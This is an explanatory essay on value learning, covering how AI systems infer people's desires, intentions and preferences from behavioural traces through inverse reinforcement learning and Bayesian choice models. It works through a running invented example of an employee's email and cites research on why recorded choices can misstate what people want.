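# Inferring a person's intentions from behavioural traces for value learning

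## What does it mean to learn what a person wants from a record of what they did?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn what people want or value, instead of having programmers write it in by hand. One source it can learn from is the behavioural trace, which is any record a person's activity leaves, such as a click, a purchase, a keystroke or a deleted sentence. The system uses these traces to estimate what the person wants, then acts on the estimate, for instance by drafting their emails or arranging their diary.

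Researchers turned to learning goals because goals written by hand kept going wrong. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a simple system to recognise positive emotion in faces and voices, then build a powerful one that maximises the emotion recognised. Soares points out that the powerful system would score best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. The goal counts happy-looking things but leaves out their size and moral worth, and a system that maximises the count may drive whatever the goal omits to an extreme. Programmers could require that the emotions come from real humans, and then forbid drugs, but each patch closes one route and leaves the system searching for the next. Soares suggests learning from examples instead, as in image recognition. Nobody can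 write out a rule for spotting a cat in a video, but engineers can train a recogniser on examples, and perhaps they can train a system to recognise valuable outcomes in a similar way.

Rohin Shah's post *What is ambitious value learning?* considers having a system learn a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, from human behaviour. Imitation would at best let a system match the person it copies, but a system that had learned what the person was trying to achieve might achieve it better than they could. Edelman (2021), though a critic of relying on choices, sets out their practical advantages in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*. Choices are fine-grained, cover most of life, and show priorities that have survived real trade-offs. They also leave records that others can check, and people make them all day without needing to be introspective or eloquent.

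### Mara's email

In an invented example, Mara's employer has offered her a promotion. She opens a reply to her manager and types "I would rather not take the post". She stops for forty seconds, deletes the sentence, writes "Happy to discuss", and sends the email at 23:40. Her computer logs all of it.

The log contains the characters in the order Mara typed them, a forty-second gap between key presses, the deletion, the new wording and the time of sending. Saying that she hesitated is already an interpretation, because she may have spent the forty seconds thinking hard or answering a question from the next room. The log also doesn't show what she believes about the new salary and hours, what a friend said at lunch, or whether she had made up her mind before she sat down. An assistant with access to the log might offer to find a time for a meeting, draft a polite refusal, or collect information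 about the new post, and each of these would be helpful under some interpretation of the same minute or so of typing.

Traces differ in what they capture, and the main kinds are these:

- **Choices**, such as a purchase or a click on one of several links, record which option the person took and sometimes which ones they passed over.
- **Dwell time** records how long a page or passage stayed on the screen, whether or not anyone was reading it.
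- **Searches** record the words a person entered, and repeated searches record how they changed those words after seeing the results.
- **Keystrokes** record each key press with its time, which preserves the pauses and the order of composition.
- **Deletions** record text that the person produced and then removed.
- **Corrections** record the difference between what a system offered and what the person turned it into.

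*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds abandonment and follow-through to these, as when someone moves from chatting about a trip to paying for one. Such records are easy to collect because ordinary software already produces them. They are also "indirect and ambiguous proxies" for what goes on in the user, according to *TraceMind* (2026), a study that predicts what people take in while they write with an AI model. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) similarly argues that personal AI systems model the "what" of a person's behaviour and ignore the "why".

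### Desire, preference, intention, goal and value

The "why" has several parts, and everyday speech uses "wants" for all of them. One part is desire, a pull towards something. Mara can desire both the higher salary and free evenings, knowing that she cannot have both, without being irrational.

A preference ranks one option above another, as when Mara ranks her present post above the new one. Owain Evans's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), discusses two further distinctions. The first is between an actual preference, which a person has now, given what they believe, and an informed preference, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts. If Mara wants to refuse the new post because she thinks it involves weekly travel, but the company stopped the travel last year, her actual preference is to refuse and her informed preference may be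 to accept. The second is between basic preferences, for things a person wants for their own sake, and derived preferences, for things they want as a means to something else. If Mara dislikes the post only because it would keep her at work past six, her preference against it is derived, and an offer with fixed hours would remove it. An assistant that had stored "does not want promotions" would handle that offer badly.

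Intentions differ from desires. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) argues that people are "planning creatures" who decide in advance what they will do, and that intentions are parts of the plans they use to coordinate their activities. Because the parts of a plan have to work together, a person's intentions must be achievable together, which is not required of desires. Bratman can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing he has time for only one, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. Alonso (2024) writes in *A Hybrid View of Commitment* that "desire settles nothing". Someone may want to see a new film tonight, know that the local cinema is showing it, and stay in with a novel, without anything being wrong with the desire. Had they intended to go, they would normally at least have tried. People also tend not to reconsider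 an intention unless something relevant changes, and having an intention disposes them to decide how to carry it out.

If Mara intends to refuse, related acts should follow, such as asking when the company needs an answer or starting another draft. Several such acts are better evidence than one email. But some intentions leave no trace for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a person who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. Intentions can also be incomplete. Bratman (1987) treats them as elements of partial plans, so Mara may have decided to talk to her manager without deciding what to say.

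An observer who is certain that an act was deliberate still cannot infer from that alone what the person intended. Bratman argues for this with the example of an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. Both targets are hard to hit, there is a reward for hitting either, and the player knows that the machines are linked so that it is impossible to hit both. Trying for both is sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one. If the player hits the first target through skill, they hit it intentionally. But the two attempts were alike, so if the player intended to hit the first target, they also intended to hit the second, and nobody can rationally hold two intentions that they know to be incompatible. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that thing. Mara would be in the player's position if she sent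 her manager a warm reply and applied for a job elsewhere the next morning, trying both options without having settled on either.

Engineers often use the word "intention" more loosely. *Act2Intention* (2026), a paper on mobile phone assistants, describes a program that waits until it has 70 unprocessed descriptions of screen actions. A model then sorts them into groups and describes the intention behind each group. The program stores every group except the latest, presumably because the person may still be in the middle of that activity. Here, an "intention" is a description of a stretch of activity, whether or not the person had decided on anything.

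Long-term goals and values are further removed from recorded actions. A long-term goal is something a person pursues over months or years and across different parts of life. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) observes that most systems that infer goals from traces either stop at the level of a task or session or ask the person to spell out the larger aim. Values are more general still. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) treats preferences as dependent on the options at hand, and values such as frugality as higher-order goals that someone has to interpret before they point to any particular act. Edelman distinguishes a value from a means by asking whether the person would gladly hand the activity to a clone if the results were the same. Most people would let a clone watch the road for them, which makes that a means, but few would have it be honest with their friends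 in their place, which makes honesty a value.

All five can differ in a single email. Suppose Mara desires the recognition, prefers her present post, and intends only to have a conversation on Monday. Her long-term goal is to retrain as a teacher, and she values being honest with people. "Happy to discuss" then fits her intention, hides her preference and fits poorly with her value, while her long-term goal doesn't appear in the log. If Mara instead wanted the job and typed the first sentence in a moment of nerves, she could have produced the same keystrokes.

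Researchers often fail to separate these concepts. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, analysed 172 papers and found authors using values, goals and preferences interchangeably for what an AI system should match. Some developers of assistants distinguish them more carefully. The desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026) condenses its detailed notes on a user into a short model of underlying intentions, and is instructed, "Do not treat a recurring application, domain, or task as a preference." For example, someone who files expenses every Friday may not like doing it.

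### Revealed and stated preferences

Economists faced this problem long before researchers in value learning did. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, and the idea goes back to Paul Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). Older theories explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction that goods give. Samuelson hoped to base the theory of the consumer on observable choices and free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", a phrase the economist Alan Isaac quotes in lecture notes.

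A shopper facing prices *p* buys a basket of goods *x*. The shopper could also have afforded any other basket *y* that cost no more (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*), so buying *x* reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. Consistency then requires that if the same shopper ever buys *y* at other prices *p′*, *x* must cost more than *y* at those prices (*p′·x* > *p′·y*). None of this refers to the shopper's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely declined to follow Samuelson in defining preference by choice, and that the usual interpretation today is psychological. Samuelson also warned in the 1938 article, as Edelman recalls, that nothing in it addressed welfare, or what makes people better off.

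The method reveals less about Mara's preferences than it seems to. Late in the evening, she sent "Happy to discuss" when she could have sent the refusal. This shows that she preferred sending one email to sending the other at that time, but not which job she preferred, because she was not choosing between jobs.

The economist Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, raised a deeper objection, that choice reflects more than preference. He uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both keep quiet. Two prisoners who care only about their own sentences might still keep quiet because they follow a rule against betraying a partner. Both then get shorter sentences than if both had acted on their preferences. An observer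 who infers their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that they care about each other. Similarly, if people at Mara's company never turn down a manager in writing, her "Happy to discuss" may reflect that custom and reveal little about what she wants.

Current AI training relies on the assumption that Sen attacked. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they favour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this practice to revealed preference theory, which it says AI researchers have largely adopted without considering alternatives. Most of the 94 papers it reviews never define values and use preferences in their place. One drawback, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), is that reinforcement learning from human feedback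 treats a deep moral commitment the same way as a superficial liking.

The obvious remedy is to ask people for their stated preferences, which are the preferences they report when asked. Mara could tell her assistant that she wants to keep her present job. But answering is also something a person does at a particular moment, with the information they have then. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had eight people rate their conversations with AI models, and prompted them again when a later event, such as a booking confirmation, suggested that they had acted on the advice. The study gathered 71 follow-ups over two weeks. Trust was one of the ratings that changed most, and most of those changes were downward, often after people had checked the advice against other sources. With eight participants this is only weak evidence, but it counts against treating a person's first answer as their true preference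 and their behaviour as an approximation of it.

Whatever kind of evidence a system uses, it usually stores what it has learned as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. Mara's might give 5 to keeping her present post, 3 to the new one and −4 to offending her manager. This format suits preferences well but intentions poorly, because a person may have settled on one of two options that have the same number. Bratman emphasises such cases. An assistant that knew only the numbers could book Mara onto one of two equally good trains when she had already settled on the other. A learner must also assume something about how wants turn into actions, because Mara's email depended on her beliefs and planning as well as her wants, as Evans stresses about choices in general. That assumption is the learner's choice model, and inverse reinforcement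 learning, the standard technique for inferring a reward function from behaviour, requires one.

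## How does an algorithm work back from actions to goals?

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) allow the starting point to be either recorded behaviour or a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation.

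Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, meaning that the person always did what best served their wants. They described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy would be optimal, then gave three algorithms for choosing one of them. Two need the whole policy, while the third works from a limited number of recorded action sequences, which is all anyone would have for a real person.

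Far too many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. One that gives every outcome the same reward makes any behaviour optimal, because no action scores better than another. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions on which the observed policy scores clearly better than the alternatives. This produces an answer, but the preference comes from the researchers, not from the data, and later proofs show how far behaviour leaves the reward function undetermined.

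An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour also handles inconsistent people badly. Suppose Mara chooses four times between training new staff and preparing budgets, and picks training three times and budgets once. If she never picks the task she values less, her three choices of training imply that she values it at least as much as budgets, and her one choice of budgets implies the reverse. Both can be true only if she values the two equally, so the algorithm would have to conclude that she is indifferent, even though she picked training more often.

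### The Bayesian version

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning drops the perfect chooser, and it keeps many candidate reward functions in play instead of picking one. The learner gives each candidate a prior probability, which is how plausible it is before any data come in. The choice model then supplies the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with that reward function would have acted as this person did. Bayes' rule combines the two:

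P(*r* | data) = P(data | *r*) × P(*r*) / P(data)

Here *r* is a candidate reward function, and P(*r* | data) is its posterior probability, meaning its probability after the learner accounts for the data. P(data) is the average likelihood across all candidates, weighted by their priors. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

The usual choice model is the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of an action *a* grows exponentially with *u(a)*, the amount that the person wants it:

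P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*u(a)*)

To get the probability that a person picks an option, the learner divides exp(β*u*) for that option by the sum of exp(β*u*) over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. Someone with a β of 0 picks at random, and someone with a very high β almost always picks the best option. Someone with a negative β tends to pick worse options.

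In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the Boltzmann rule on the grounds that it follows if we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available on average, and assume as little as possible beyond that. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. They also point out that the Bayesian method Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007 is exactly this combination of Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann rule.

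We can apply it to Mara's four choices by comparing two hypotheses, each with a prior of 50%. Either A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0, or the reverse. With β = 1, a person who prefers A chooses it with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73%, and chooses B with probability 27%. If Mara prefers A, the likelihood of her four choices is 0.73³ × 0.27, or about 0.105. If she prefers B, it is 0.27³ × 0.73, or about 0.014. The posterior probability that she prefers A is 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.014), or 88%.

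There is a shortcut. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by *e*^β, and each choice of B divides them by the same amount, so her record leaves odds of *e*^(2β) to 1. This makes it easy to see what other values of β would do:

| β | How often Mara takes what she prefers, according to the choice model | Posterior probability that she prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
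| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% |

The rows use the same data and differ only in the choice model, but the answer moves from near certainty that Mara prefers A to a fairly strong belief that she prefers B. The model in the last row could apply if Mara takes on the work she dislikes so that her colleagues don't have to do it.

The learner can also estimate β from the record to some extent. If Mara prefers A, a β of about 1.1 fits best, because it gives her a 75% chance of taking A, which matches three choices out of four. But a β of −1.1 combined with a preference for B fits equally well and predicts the same future choices, so watching her for longer wouldn't separate the two.

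Most behaviour is also more complicated than four separate choices. Opening a reply window is valuable to Mara only for what it lets her do afterwards. For sequences like this, *u(a)* has to include everything the action leads to. The learner must therefore work out, for each candidate reward function, a good plan from each situation the person might be in, which takes most of the computation.

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, report that engineers often ask them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into their systems, and that none exists. The assumption that people are rational can be applied to any new situation, but it is false. The long list of known biases is more accurate in particular cases, but it is hard to tell which bias will matter in a new one. Large datasets help. A neural network trained on the full set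 of human decisions about more than 10,000 pairs of gambles predicted people's choices better than every existing psychological theory. A model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with much less data. However, few of the decisions in Mara's log have stated odds and payoffs like those gambles.

### How people read each other

People often infer goals from actions, and psychologists have used the same mathematics to describe how. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that an observer assumes other people plan fairly sensibly towards their goals, and uses Bayes' rule to reason back from their actions to those goals.

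In a test of this, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each animation stopped before the dot arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the dot's path, the position of one goal, and whether the wall in the middle of the maze had a gap in it.

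A dot going round the end of a solid wall could equally well have been heading for goal A or goal B. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, and the dot still went round, people thought B less likely. The dot moved in exactly the same way in both cases, so the participants must have been considering what else it could have done.

Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of several models. The predictions of a model in which the dot had a single fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model in which the goal could change along the way reached 0.97. A crude rule based only on the dot's last move reached 0.96, because in most of the animations the last move revealed the goal. But the rule failed when the latest moves were ambiguous. People who had seen the dot pass up the gap still rated A nearly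 twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about the same rating.

A second experiment separated the models more clearly. Another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model fell to 0.57, and the model with changing goals stayed at 0.95.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5, and the model with changing goals fitted best with β = 2. The fixed-goal model can only explain a detour as a mistake, so it fits the same path best by assuming a less reliable agent. A low estimate of β can therefore mean that the learner's hypotheses are too simple. Mara's one choice of B looks like a slip if her preferences never change, but she may have wanted a rest after training new staff for three weeks running.

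All these correlations measure agreement with human judgement. They are good evidence that people reason in roughly this way about dots in mazes, but they don't show that this reasoning correctly identifies real people's goals.

### What the person turned down

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, looked more closely at the role of the alternatives. One of their worked examples supposes that each item on offer is worth either 1 or 2 to the person choosing, with a prior probability of 40% that it is worth 2. The value of an option is the sum of its items, and people choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. How much an observer learns about item X then depends on what the person gave up to get it:

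| The person chose | The person turned down | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X and A together | X and B together | 40% |
| X and A together | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | A, and also B as a separate option | 56% |

The person ends up with X in every row. In the first row they would have got X whatever they did, so the observer learns nothing about whether they like it, and the probability stays at 40%. In the last row they picked X alone over two alternatives, which is the strongest evidence of the four that they like it.

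To test whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students a set of cards showing 47 such choices. For about half of the students, the items were sweets, and they ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. The rank correlation between their average ranking and the model's was 0.98. For the other students, the items were electric shocks, and they ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person could tolerate shock X. The model did a little worse, at 0.90 or 0.93 depending on how it compared one person's preferences with another's.

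A choice means something different when the options are shocks instead of sweets. Almost anyone would take two sweets over one, so that choice reveals little. Accepting two shocks when one was available is very strange, unless those two shocks don't bother the person much.

Using the whole of Bayes' rule also mattered. Jern and colleagues tried ranking the choices only by how likely each would be if X were the person's favourite, ignoring how likely the choice was overall. For sweets, this ranking had a correlation of −0.51 with the students' ranking. The method gives a high rank to a "choice" with only one option, because a person who loves X would certainly have taken it, even though everyone else would have too. In a later experiment, they found that participants didn't expect others to choose the best option every time, which fits a β that is positive but not enormous.

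### Reading any trace as a choice

The students could see every option on the card, but behavioural traces rarely come with a list of what else the person might have done. Jeon and colleagues address this with reward-rational implicit choice, which treats each piece of behaviour as an approximately rational choice from a set of options that may never have been written down. The learner has to specify that set and a "grounding", which translates each option into the course of events it would bring about. The Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule then apply as before.

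Switching off a robot is a simple example. The person can press the switch, which makes the robot stand still from then on, or do nothing, which lets it carry on with what it was about to do. Pressing the switch therefore shows that the person would rather have the robot stand still than carry on, and the robot can learn to avoid similar plans. Even the state of a room can count as a choice. If a paved path and an untrodden carpet lead to the same place, people have presumably been avoiding the carpet.

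The method also uses what people leave unsaid as evidence. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted the robot to stay where it was would have said so. The same reasoning applies to Mara's email. If she had wanted to accept the promotion, she could have written "Yes, I'd love to", so "Happy to discuss" is some evidence that she doesn't simply want to accept.

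But this works only if she was considering a plain yes. If she had already decided to settle the matter face to face, she was only choosing whether to reply that night or the next morning.

Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set of options is unstated, a learner may get it wrong and draw worse conclusions as a result. Suppose that on two of the three days when Mara took A, a colleague had already claimed the budgets, so A was the only work left. Those two choices are not evidence of her preference. That leaves one choice of A and one of B, which puts the probability that she prefers A back at 50%, whatever β is. A learner that thought both kinds of work were available every time would still put it at 88% with β = 1, and at 99.8% with β = 3. Assuming that Mara chooses more reliably makes the mistake worse, because the learner then treats the two forced choices as stronger evidence.

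Jeon and colleagues also show how to combine different kinds of trace. The learner multiplies their likelihoods, and it can use a separate β for each kind, so that a deliberate correction counts for more than a stray click. Multiplying assumes that the traces are independent once the reward function is fixed, which is doubtful for the record of a single evening. If Mara was exhausted, her tiredness may have affected the pause, the deletion and the final wording, and a learner that counts them as three separate pieces of evidence will be too confident.

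Some people act to teach the system rather than to get the best result for themselves, so their behaviour does not fit the scheme. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, a doctoral thesis that develops the same approach, Milli (2022) proves that even for these people, assuming ordinary reward-rational choice is more robust than modelling them as teachers. Experiments with human data support this.

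For recommendations on Twitter, Milli found it too difficult to model every like, click and reply as a rational choice. In the thesis, Milli instead assumed rationality only for one rare but explicit signal, such as a user asking not to see a post, and used it to work out how the other signals relate to what users value. This narrower assumption is sensible, but it requires at least one kind of trace whose meaning is fairly clear.

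### Learning from plans that fail

The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random slips in carrying out an action. Many real mistakes happen earlier, when someone doesn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who make this kind of mistake.

The main test is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one example, a player who wants the blue gem uses their only key on a door that brings them closer to it. They get stuck because they didn't realise they needed to collect two more keys first. Some earlier plan-recognition methods assume that the goal is always achievable, so they can't infer the player's goal once the player is stuck. An observer who allows for short-sighted planning can still infer it, because opening that door makes sense only for someone who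 wants the blue gem.

In the model, the player examines a limited number of possible positions, picks a promising one, heads for it, and plans again on arrival. The limit varies at random, so the player sometimes looks far ahead and sometimes hardly at all. The inference algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and discards any that have become very unlikely. It extends a plan only when the player reaches its end, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance.

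Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning based on the Boltzmann rule. Eight people judged the player's goal on ten routes, six of which involved inefficiency or failure. The new algorithm's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, and the older method's at 0.51. On one route the player picked up a key, then turned back to fetch another, which suggested the goal was the blue gem. The older method continued to favour the yellow one, because under the Boltzmann rule individual moves are noisy and the player might well have turned back by accident.

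The results for accuracy are more mixed. Halfway through the gem mazes, the new algorithm ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, compared with 60% for a version of the older method that received the player's complete route in advance. Three quarters of the way through, that version was ahead, at 80% to 74%. It was also ahead throughout a computer security task with 20 possible goals. However, a real assistant can't know the route in advance, and without it the older method did no better than guessing on either task.

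The algorithm had an advantage in these tests because the inefficient routes came from the same planning model that it assumes. A small trial with routes from five people is more relevant to real use. In that trial, again three quarters of the way through, the algorithm ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% of the time in a task of spelling words with blocks. These results are encouraging, but the algorithm chose from only three possible goals in the mazes and five in the block task, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that human goals have no such limit.

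An abandoned plan is harder to interpret than a failed one. Suppose Mara searches for the company's travel policy, reaches a page that asks for a password she has forgotten, and closes the browser. A learner that looked only at what she achieved would infer nothing from this, while one that allows for failed plans could infer that she wanted to know about travel. But she might also have decided that she didn't care about the travel after all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model assumes a single fixed goal, so it can't represent that change. Baker and colleagues' model can, but it puts no limit on how far ahead people plan. To tell giving up from changing one's mind, a learner would need to represent both changing goals and limited planning, and would probably need more evidence, such as whether Mara tries again the next day.

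### Letting a language model supply the hypotheses

In all this work, researchers wrote down the possible goals by hand. That is feasible for three gems but not for everything Mara might want from an email. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead. Given a description of a situation and a question about someone's state of mind, the language model proposes a few hypotheses about what the person believes or wants. It also estimates the probabilities for Bayes' rule, such as how likely someone with a certain goal and belief would be to act as this person did. The program then does the Bayesian calculation.

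AutoToM also selects which mental states to include. It starts with as few as possible, and if the answer is too uncertain, it adds another, such as a belief or a goal, or includes earlier parts of the story. In one example, a florist sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM's first attempt leaves out her goal and actions, and gives a 50% probability that she believes the roses are fresh. Adding them lets it use the fact that she is making the bouquet for a customer, which she would be unlikely to do with roses she knew were ruined.

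Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about what people in stories and videos think and want. It answered 81% correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it runs on, answered 63% correctly on its own. A version in which researchers specified the relevant mental states by hand scored 83%, so automating that step lost little accuracy. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a current model might need less help. The test material is also much tidier than a person's activity log, because the questions have definite right answers and computer programs generated many of the stories.

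The system sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or misses a mental state that matters, and its probability estimates can be poor when several hypotheses are similar. Its stopping rule also rewards certainty, with no way to check whether a confident answer is correct.

AutoToM still relies on a choice model, but it uses the language model's probability estimates instead of an explicit formula. In Mara's case, the language model would have to estimate how likely someone who wants to refuse a promotion is to write "Happy to discuss". Without other information about Mara, it would presumably base that estimate on how people in general write to their managers. If she is blunter or more polite than most people, the estimate will be wrong for her, and an engineer will have no β to inspect and correct.

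## Why can a log of choices misstate what a person wants?

The Boltzmann rule allows for random mistakes, and models of limited planning allow for people who don't think far enough ahead. Neither fits someone who regularly does something they would rather not do. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner never runs out of milk and discovers new foods they enjoy. But they can't resist Doritos, and used to limit themselves by buying only a few small bags. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger ones, then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. Nobody is trying to exploit the owner, since the manufacturer profits only if people like the pantry enough to buy another or tell their friends.

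The pantry predicts its owner's eating very well, but it was meant to serve the owner's preferences. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, and the learner has to work back to that state from behaviour. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's instruments record only how long sound takes to return, and the crew needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances. The need for interpretation is easier to miss with a purchase or a click than with an echo, because a purchase or a click seems to show directly what someone wants.

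Recording a thousand more evenings would improve the pantry's estimate of how likely the owner is to eat whatever is on the shelf, but not its estimate of whether they are glad afterwards. Inferring that from what they eat requires a choice model that allows for temptation, and more records of eating don't provide one.

The same problem arises when developers automate expert judgement. They train X-ray-reading systems on radiologists' diagnoses, although they want the systems to learn the radiologists' expertise. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues know of no such system that accounts for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working before each diagnosis. An assistant that learned to write like Mara from emails she sent at 23:40 might learn how she writes when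 she is tired.

### A person in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of someone scrolling through posts or videos as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's actual ones. If an item appeals to system 1, the person goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

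Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the person consumes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, so a *q* of 0.9 gives ten. Each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. Once system 2 has had enough, the person still carries on for as long as the items keep appealing to system 1. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, or four when *p* is 0.8. They are worth nothing to system 2, and each costs *W* in lost time. Adding the phases together gives the expected benefit *S* and the expected session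 length *T*:

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the person never opens the app, so both are zero.

Suppose Mara watches cooking videos in the evening, with *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.8, she watches 14 videos on average, and her benefit is 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1. If *q* is 13/14 and *p* is 0, she also watches 14 on average, but she wants to watch all of them, so her benefit is 7. Average session length doesn't distinguish the two cases.

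Now suppose the company keeps *q* at 0.9 and tries out more and more moreish videos:

| *p* | Average session length *T* | Benefit to Mara *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees sessions getting steadily longer until Mara suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. They suggest this could explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

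More detailed records would help in some cases. Session lengths vary more when *q* is 13/14 and *p* is 0 than when *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.8, so a company that examined the full distribution of session lengths could tell those two cases apart. But swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change that distribution. If *v* is 3, a user with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8 gets a benefit of 16, while one with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9 gets a benefit of 1. Both average 14 items, and the company couldn't tell the users apart however many session lengths it recorded.

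Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better videos, so moreishness isn't always bad for the user. Suppose that *v* = 1.5 + *p*, while *q* stays at 0.9. As *p* rises, Mara's benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, when she watches about 12 videos per session, and then falls to zero as her sessions lengthen to about 24 videos. Longer sessions therefore indicate greater benefit only up to a point, and their length doesn't show where that point is.

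Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company cares only about its users' welfare, so the harm in their model comes entirely from treating choices as preferences. A browser add-on that re-ranked posts on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it had only the same records. The model is theoretical, so it shows that engagement and benefit can diverge but doesn't estimate how often they do.

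### Help that makes things worse

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) simulates a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie to show what can happen when an assistant acts on this kind of mistake. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while system 2 values the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. System 2 makes the choice, but resisting temptation takes effort, which subtracts ψ times the value system 1 gives up. The smoothie is then worth 1 − ψ overall and the donut −1, so the dieter takes the smoothie only if ψ is 2 or less.

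Choosing for tomorrow is easier, because system 1 gives less weight to the future. If one day's delay multiplies a reward by 0.99 for system 2 and by 0.6 for system 1, the dieter orders the smoothie for tomorrow whenever ψ is 3.3 or less. Someone with a ψ of 3 will therefore eat a donut today and order the kale smoothie for tomorrow. A rational agent with one stable set of preferences would not reverse its choice this way.

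Peysakhovich then put the donut and the smoothie on a grid, raised ψ to 5, and had the dieter walk to one of them from various starting points. Dieters who started far enough from the donut detoured around it to avoid temptation, while those who started close to it ate it. Inverse reinforcement learning that assumed a rational agent wrongly inferred that the dieter liked donuts, because under that assumption nothing else could explain why those who started nearby ate them. It did so even with plenty of data and the correct discount rates. An assistant that relied on this result would offer the dieter a donut rather than nothing, which would make the dieter worse off by system 2's standards.

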